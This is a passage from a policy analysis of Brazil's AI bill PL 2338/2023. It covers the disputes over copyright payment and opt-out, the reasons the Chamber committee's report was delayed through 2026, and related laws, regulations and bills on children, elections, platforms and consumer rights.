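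The institute fears that disclosure under article 62 would reveal the datasets and methods that give startups a competitive advantage, and it suggests naming only the databases. The article already protects trade secrets and calls for a summary, so the two positions may differ little. The bigger problem is that an illustrator who reads the name of a huge database in a short summary still doesn't know whether it contains her drawings. Schirru would let rights holders ask the company directly, and wants safeguards against companies that claim secrecy just to avoid answering.

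The institute also says payment would burden startups as well as large companies, and it proposes replacing the legal duty to pay with encouragement for voluntary deals. Branco also worries about cost, because large companies can afford licences whose price keeps small ones out of the market. Article 65 partly addresses this by tying the price to the company's size, but it exempts nobody.

Brazilian newspapers have had mixed results with voluntary deals. João Brant, from the presidency's communications office, told the 10 September hearing that OpenAI had stopped answering *Folha de S.Paulo*'s emails about an agreement while its crawlers still visited the site 45,000 times a month. *Folha* sued, and the case ended in a settlement. *O Estado de S. Paulo* has licensed its content to OpenAI. Both are large newspapers with much more bargaining power than a local news site.

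In the same hearing, transcribed by the Câmara dos Deputados, Branco raised the most serious objection to article 65. Under the Berne Convention, the law of the country where someone claims protection governs the claim. If a developer trains on Brazilian novels in a country that allows it for free, the novelists must sue there, under that country's rules. A startup that trains in São Paulo would therefore pay, while a foreign rival could train elsewhere and sell its chatbot in Brazil without paying, so Brazil would lose both the training and the royalties.

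Brant replied that developers could also go abroad to escape an opt-out system. They could do so to train on works whose owners have opted out, but they would have less reason to leave if they could use everything else for free.

The government has since accepted much of Branco's point. *Impactos na comunicação social do PL 2338/2023* (2026), a presentation by the culture ministry's copyright secretary, Marcos Alves de Souza, lists six changes the government has proposed to Ribeiro. One would require payment whenever a system is on the Brazilian market, wherever it was trained. This would remove the advantage of training abroad, but Branco warns that applying Brazilian law to foreign training could cause problems under international law.

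### Paying for training or for commercial use

Article 65 makes developers pay for the works they put into a system. The main alternative is a levy on what they earn from it. Schirru describes a charge on subscriptions, or on the revenue of generative AI companies operating in Brazil, with the proceeds going into a fund. Maranhão, in *IA Generativa e Direitos Autorais*, also links authors' pay to the value companies gain from the commercial use of generative AI.

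A levy avoids the need to trace each work. Tracing is hard when a developer trains one model on the output of another, because this breaks the link to the original works. Licence fees may also be tiny once divided. If a developer paid R$100 million for a collection of 10 billion texts and images, an equal split would give each item one centavo. A fund could also support people who hold no valuable catalogue, or sites such as Wikipedia that give their content away.

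But a levy can't simply replace copyright. Marina Pita, also from the presidency's communications office, pointed out at a debate on 3 August 2026 that copyright is a private right, so holders could still sue a company that had paid the levy. This type of levy, known in Brazil as a *Cide*, would also need its own law. Schirru agrees that it doesn't belong in the AI bill and says it could exist alongside licences. Souza opposes discussing it now because he expects companies to complain of paying twice and Congress to keep only the levy, probably at a low rate.

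The government would instead fix the licensing model. Individuals would have a right to payment that they could not waive or transfer, and both individuals and small firms would have to use collecting societies. These changes address Ribeiro's concern, raised in September 2025, that developers would license famous works and leave out small creators. They also address Branco's complaint that article 65 directs payment to "holders", who are often publishers or record companies rather than authors.

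Victor Drummond, who heads the actors' association Interartis, told the committee that even small payments matter. He said that during the pandemic about 1,200 of the association's 3,000 members asked it for help, many of them for R$600 to buy food, and that it could help only about a hundred of them.

Branco accepts that an inalienable right could work for existing works, but it does not help an illustrator who gets no work next year because clients use AI instead. Souza answers that the illustrator would at least earn something from her past work. If she is just starting out, she has little past work to license, and public funding, perhaps from a levy, would help her more.

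The government and Morato also want a separate payment for the commercial use of AI output. It isn't clear who would pay it, the developer or the customer, such as a designer who sells an AI-made poster.

### Opting out and live search

Article 64 doesn't specify how a newspaper should refuse. The usual method is robots.txt, a text file on a website that lists pages crawlers (programs that collect web pages) should not fetch. The newspaper could name a chatbot company's crawler in the file and bar it from the whole site. The file is only a request, so a crawler can ignore it. It also doesn't cover copies on other sites or help a freelance writer who doesn't control the site where their work appears.

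The Instituto Millenium also wants an opt-out, but its proposal would let developers mine any work for free unless the author had objected in advance in a machine-readable form. Under the Senate text, a newspaper that does nothing can still claim payment.

Souza says some European publishers who opted out lost their place in search results. The government therefore wants companies to provide technical means of opting out, and wants to ban retaliation against anyone who uses them.

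News publishers are affected by chatbots' live web searches as well as by training. Diogo Cortiz, a researcher at the Catholic University of São Paulo, told the committee that a chatbot trained entirely on licensed works can still search the web to answer a question about today's news. Developers can't list the pages it will use in advance, as they can with training data, because the pages depend on future questions. Article 62 of the bill may extend the disclosure duty to live search, since its definition of development includes "application", although Cortiz thinks the bill overlooks this stage. He considers the duty unworkable for live search.

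Payment may be easier for live search than for training. Cortiz cited ProRata, a company whose chatbot estimates how much each source contributed to an answer. If 60% of an answer came from one newspaper, that newspaper could receive 60% of the fee.

According to Souza's presentation, the share of news-related searches that ended without a click rose from 56% to almost 69% between May 2024 and May 2025, and visits to news sites from search engines fell by about a quarter. Souza also cites a 55% fall in search traffic at Business Insider, but that fall is measured from April 2022, before ChatGPT existed, so AI may not explain all of it.

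### Keep, amend or delete?

Ribeiro has not committed himself to a position in the hearing record. On 10 September 2025 he asked how developers could pay for training without moving it abroad, and said he didn't know how to deal with search engines. He wanted the law to recognise authors even after they sell their rights, but warned that his remarks had nothing to do with what he would write.

By July 2026, some copyright lawyers feared that the section might be removed. Gandelman, who chairs the copyright committee of the Institute of Brazilian Lawyers, wrote on 8 July that the Chamber was discussing removing all or part of it. She wrote this in a motion asking the committee to study the issue, not in an opinion of the institute, and she didn't name anyone who wants the removal.

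The Social Communication Council, which advises Congress on media, held the debate on 3 August. The council was still waiting for Ribeiro's report, according to Senado Notícias' *Marco legal da IA deve proteger jornalismo e direitos autorais, aponta debate* (2026). None of the five invited speakers represented an AI company. Souza urged the Chamber to pass the bill with the government's changes. Carla Egydio, a council member who had spoken for digital news outlets at the September hearing, said Congress could either decide the matter itself or leave it to the courts.

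Deleting the section would not make training free. According to the council's transcript, even Branco, who criticised article 65, agreed with Souza that current law doesn't authorise training on protected works without permission. Souza counts at least seven violations for each work and each use. Brazilian courts have decided few such cases, so companies might still do better under current law, either because judges accept that training isn't copying or because most authors can't afford to sue. Article 30's duties on training data would still apply to general-purpose models with systemic risk. Universities would lose the exception in article 63 and again need permission for data mining.

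## What has delayed the committee's report?

Ribeiro missed deadlines in November 2025 and May 2026, and by August the Chamber had not set a new one. In June, Motta attributed the delay to an unfinished report, a blocked voting agenda and the need to talk to the Senate. Lawyers who follow the bill also cite the October elections and disputes over the bill's content.

### The missed dates

The hearings ended on 30 September 2025, but the opinion planned for 25 November did not appear. Brasscom, a trade association of technology companies, responded to the delay by pressing for tax incentives for data centres, in a press release that BNamericas published on 16 December, *With postponement of AI bill, Brasscom urges Congress to immediately advance Redata* (2025).

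The government had introduced its bill on the oversight system, PL 6237/2025, on 8 December, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Law establishing the National System for the Development, Regulation, and Governance*. On 31 December, Baumert (2025) wrote in *Consensus emerges on AI governance as Brazil closes the year* that the two bills and the data-centre incentives still offered a clear roadmap, though she expected results to take time.

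Motta and Ribeiro then agreed on new dates. TozziniFreire's *Without A Legal Framework, ANPD And Sectoral Regulators Advance AI Regulation* (2026), a law firm's summary dated 21 August, gives them as 19 May 2026 for the opinion and 27 May for the plenary vote. The committee would have had eight days to debate and approve the opinion and send the bill on. Outsiders would have had the same eight days to read the opinion, unless Ribeiro had published a draft first, as the signatories of the December open letter wanted.

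Both dates passed without an opinion. On 7 June, *IA, maioridade penal e Banco Central estarão no centro da agenda* (Sobreira, 2026) listed AI regulation among the week's main topics in Congress. Two days later, Motta ruled out a vote that week. By 16 July, the vote had been postponed until after the elections, according to Startupi's *Congresso adia fechamento do Marco Legal e IA habitará no limbo legal* (2026).

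On 1 October, three days before the first round of voting, the Chamber was still discussing the bill, which had 37 other bills attached to it, according to Senado Notícias' *Descartada em encontro de EUA e China, regulação da IA é analisada* (2026). No draft, substitute text or new date appears to have followed by early December.

### Motta's reasons

On his way into the 9 June meeting where party leaders set the week's votes, Motta told reporters that the Chamber first had to see how Ribeiro's report would turn out. He also mentioned the "blocking of the agenda" (*trancamento da pauta*) and said a conversation with the Senate was under way (quoted in Lins, 2026, *Motta adia votação da regulamentação da IA e aguarda acordo com Senado*).

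The blocked agenda explains the least of the delay. Under Brazil's constitution, the president can declare one of his own bills urgent, and if either house of Congress doesn't vote on the bill within 45 days, that house must suspend most other votes until it does. An overdue provisional measure (a presidential decree with the force of law) can have a similar effect. Either can delay plenary votes by a few weeks, but neither stops a rapporteur from presenting an opinion to his committee.

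The talks with the Senate matter more, because senators could reject the Chamber's changes and send their own text to the president of the Republic. A deal before the vote would avoid that. But the two houses can't settle much until they know what Ribeiro wants to change, so the unfinished report is also partly delaying the talks.

Motta has the main say over what the plenary votes on, so he could have taken the bill there without an opinion. He has waited for Ribeiro instead. Waiting may be sensible with a bill that affects so many industries, but the delay is partly Motta's decision.

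### Disputed provisions, elections and trade

The law firm TozziniFreire attributes the postponements to political deadlock, a lack of consensus on "sensitive provisions" and the electoral calendar. No official has published a list of the provisions holding up the report.

Copyright is the most likely cause of the delay. The Rio Times' *Brazil A.I. Copyright Law Could Deter Investment, Critics Warn* calls it the most contentious issue in the debate. The technology industry argues that compulsory payment for copyrighted works would push training abroad, undermining both R$23 billion (about $4.1 billion) of government investment in AI and the incentives for data centres. The argument is stronger for the incentives, because a tax break for data centres achieves nothing if companies build elsewhere. The R$23 billion is part of the national AI plan, which the government can carry out wherever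 foreign companies train their models.

At the September 2025 hearing, Ribeiro raised doubts about payment, which supports this explanation. The government's later proposals show that the copyright section was still being negotiated in 2026.

The elections explain part of the delay. On 4 October Brazilians voted for president, all 513 deputies and two-thirds of the Senate, and most deputies spent August and September campaigning. Barbieri Advogados' *Brazil's AI Act*, another law firm's analysis, predicted that Congress would probably leave the bill until 2027 if it did not pass it by August. But the first deadline fell more than ten months before the elections, and the second more than four months before.

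The Chamber also voted on a contested technology bill after the elections. *Votação do PL das big techs deverá ficar para a próxima semana* (Vilanova, 2026) reports that on 17 November Motta expected a vote the following week on a bill about competition in digital markets. Deputies finished voting on it on 3 December, slightly later than he expected. That bill had a rapporteur with a text to vote on. The AI bill did not, and this explains its lack of progress in November better than the calendar does.

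The effect of American trade pressure is harder to assess. In July 2025 the United States opened an investigation into Brazil's trade practices, including digital trade. Neither Motta's June statement nor TozziniFreire's summary connects the investigation with the AI bill. The investigation may have made some deputies more cautious, but the Chamber still passed the digital markets bill, which is aimed more directly at large American platforms.

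The number of attached bills probably explains little of the delay. Ribeiro's opinion has to address each of them, but a rapporteur can recommend rejecting dozens of bills in a single paragraph. They matter more as a sign of how many different laws deputies have in mind.

Demarest's *Artificial intelligence reignites debates in the Brazilian House of Representatives* (2026) describes two bills that reached the Chamber within two days in February 2026, but does not specify whether either was attached. PL 704/2026 would centre national AI policy on fighting corruption and reducing inequality. PL 762/2026 would require high-impact systems to obtain a certificate from the ANPD before they operate in Brazil, a much stricter requirement than the impact assessment in the Senate text.

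### What Ribeiro has said he wants

Ribeiro has said little about the content of his report. In early June 2026, a week after the planned plenary vote, he argued for a "living law" on AI at the Lisbon Forum, on a panel about technological sovereignty and innovation, according to PB Agora's *Em Lisboa, Aguinaldo defende 'Lei Viva' para IA* (2026).

The phrase suggests a statute that can change with the technology, presumably because regulators fill in the details. Parts of the Senate text already work this way. Article 15, for instance, lets the SIA add uses to the high-risk list. If Ribeiro wants to go further, the dispute over the ANPD's powers becomes more important, because regulators would decide more of companies' duties. Companies would also find it harder to tell from the law what their future duties will be.

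He has been clearer about data centres. The government created a special tax regime for them, Redata, through a provisional measure, which took effect at once but lapsed because Congress didn't turn it into law in time. The Chamber then passed a bill with the same aim and sent it to the Senate.

At a business conference in Brasília on 17 June, reporters asked Ribeiro whether he would put the incentives in PL 2338/2023 instead. According to Sobreira, he said he had no intention of doing so because the Chamber had already voted on them openly. He had asked Rodrigo Pacheco, who wrote the AI bill, to be Redata's "godfather" in the Senate and appealed to the Senate's president, Davi Alcolumbre, to put Redata to a vote.

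Keeping Redata separate probably helps both bills. Companies can get the tax break without waiting for an agreement on copyright, and deputies can judge the AI rules without a large subsidy attached to them. But it may also remove a reason for the industry that wants Redata to help pass the AI bill. Brasscom's press release suggests that some companies were happy to take the incentives first.

In late August Ribeiro was still arguing that Brazil should not miss its opportunity in the digital economy, according to PB Agora.

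### Children, elections and social media

While the bill has been pending, several new laws, court decisions and regulations in Brazil have addressed some of the same issues, but none sets general rules for AI across the economy.

Law 15.211 of 2025, which protects children online, took effect in March 2026. It applies to digital services that minors are likely to use, whether or not they run on AI. Companies must check ages and offer tools for parents, and they may not profile children to target advertising at them. The ANPD enforces the law. It covers some of the harm that Senator Rogério Carvalho had in mind when he tried to class systems that distribute content to children as high risk, but it places duties on the service rather than requiring an assessment of the algorithm.

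The Superior Electoral Court (TSE), which runs Brazil's elections and writes the rules for campaigns, has banned deepfakes in campaigning since 2024 and requires labels on other AI-made campaign material. Startupi described the court's requirements for the 2026 elections as immediate and severe for companies. The Senate text of the bill would require AI-generated content to carry an identifier in every field and at all times, so a fake video of a candidate would fall under both sets of rules.

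In June 2025, while the committee was holding its first hearings, the Supreme Court changed the rules on platforms' liability for what their users post. Platforms had generally been liable only if they ignored a court order to remove a post. The court decided that a notice from the victim is enough for many kinds of illegal content, and it presumes liability for paid advertisements and posts spread by bot networks. Although the ruling is about illegal content rather than AI, it affects the recommendation algorithms that the Senate left off the high-risk list. Platforms now have a reason to stop their algorithms from promoting illegal posts, but no new duty to examine the effects of legal ones, such as videos that keep teenagers awake.

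### The ANPD's sandbox and sector rules

The ANPD has started a regulatory sandbox without waiting for articles 55 to 57 of the bill. According to TozziniFreire, the sandbox's first cycle began on 18 March 2026 with three companies. Metatext makes a security product for autonomous AI agents and uses synthetic data to reduce risk. Synapse AI manages railways in real time and replaces identifying details in its data with codes. Prevvine has built a medical AI system and is assessing it with health professionals.

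The ANPD's first report, on 2 July, found that the companies needed better communication with the University of São Paulo centre taking part in the project. The trial runs until December 2026. It gives the ANPD practice for the role the bill would assign it, but three companies are too few to show how a sandbox would work across the economy.

Sector regulators have moved too:

| Regulator | Measure | Overlap with PL 2338/2023 |
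|---|---|---|
| Federal Council of Medicine | Resolution 2,454/2026, in force since 26 August 2026: the doctor keeps the final decision, and AI may not give patients a diagnosis directly | Human oversight of medical systems, which the bill classes as high-risk only if they pose a significant risk |
| Anatel (telecoms) | Resolution 777/2025, of April 2025: eight principles for operators that use AI, including non-discrimination and explainability | Much the same principles, but without the bill's risk classes |
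| CVM (securities) | Resolution 246, of 30 July 2026: a new technology division | The bill's sector oversight, though the resolution creates a department rather than duties for companies |

The medical rule is the most concrete. A hospital that wants a chatbot to tell patients their test results now has to involve a doctor, however well the chatbot performs. The Senate text has no such requirement. If the bill passes, the hospital would have to follow both the bill and the council's rule, which would be stricter on this point.

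TozziniFreire takes the CVM's resolution as proof that the regulator treats AI governance as a strategic priority. That is a strong conclusion to draw from an internal reorganisation, and brokers and fund managers can't yet tell from the resolution what they will have to do.

### Other bills in the Chamber

Deputies have also been working on AI legislation outside the special committee. On 23 June 2026, two weeks after Motta ruled out a vote on the general bill, the Chamber's standing committee on science, technology and innovation approved a bill on the rights of consumers who use AI. David Soares wrote it as a substitute for three earlier bills, according to TeleSíntese's *Comissão aprova PL sobre direitos do consumidor de IA* (2026). Companies would have to tell consumers when they are dealing with AI, explain automated decisions and let a person review them. The bill would also ban discriminatory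 systems.

Much of this repeats the Senate text, with two important differences. The consumer bill covers automated credit decisions, whereas the Senate removed credit scoring from its high-risk list. Soares's bill could therefore give someone whose bank refuses a loan a right to human review that the general bill might not. It would also let consumers have their personal data deleted from training datasets, except for information that belongs to the credit system. Data Privacy Brasil has asked the special committee for a related right to refuse the use of personal data for training.

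The same standing committee approved a substitute for PL 6706/25, which would apply the data protection rules in Brazil's main internet law to data that AI systems use, according to Gazeta Digital's *Comissão aprova regra sobre uso de dados por inteligência artificial* (2026). If these bills become law before PL 2338/2023, Ribeiro or his successor will have to adapt the general rules to them.

The digital markets bill, PL 4675/25, got furthest. The government sent it to Congress in September 2025, six months after the AI bill reached the Chamber. Câmara dos Deputados' *Câmara conclui votação do projeto que regulamenta concorrência de mercados digitais* explains that the bill would create a unit in Cade, the competition authority, to investigate platforms of "systemic relevance". Cade's tribunal could then impose special obligations on them, such as making their systems work with those of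 rivals. The plenary rejected an amendment by Adriana Ventura, a vice-chair of the AI committee, to limit the obligations to those listed in the text. The bill now goes to the Senate.

It overlaps with PL 2338/2023 more in the companies it affects than in its rules. For example, Cade could act against a dominant platform for using its position to shut out a rival's chatbot, but not for dangerous advice given by the platform's own chatbot.

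Motta welcomed the vote on the digital markets bill with arguments that would also suit an AI law. He said that such a fast-changing market needs clear rules and stressed that the text forbids interference in content moderation or freedom of expression, according to Câmara dos Deputados' *Motta comemora aprovação do projeto de lei dos mercados digitais*. In the Senate, Gomes had dropped social media algorithms from the AI bill's high-risk list because of fears about freedom of expression. A similar guarantee in the AI bill might help Ribeiro keep the right's support, but it would make it harder to put the algorithms back on the list.

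### If the legislature ends first

Congress's ordinary session ends on 22 December 2026, and the legislature ends on 31 January 2027. The May timetable had allowed only eight days between the opinion and the plenary, so in theory there was still time after the digital markets vote, but Ribeiro would have needed to have a text ready.

The special committee will dissolve when the legislature ends, but the bill will not lapse. Under its internal rules, the Chamber then shelves many unfinished bills, with exceptions that include those from the Senate and the president. PL 2338/2023 came from the Senate and PL 6237/2025 from the president, so both carry over. This exception doesn't cover deputies' bills, and the Chamber may shelve some of the attached ones until their authors ask to revive them.

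Deputies will elect the Chamber's president in February 2027. Whoever wins can create another special committee or look for a quicker way to bring the bill to the plenary. Ribeiro and Canziani could resume their roles only if they have seats in the new Chamber, and a new rapporteur could start the text over.
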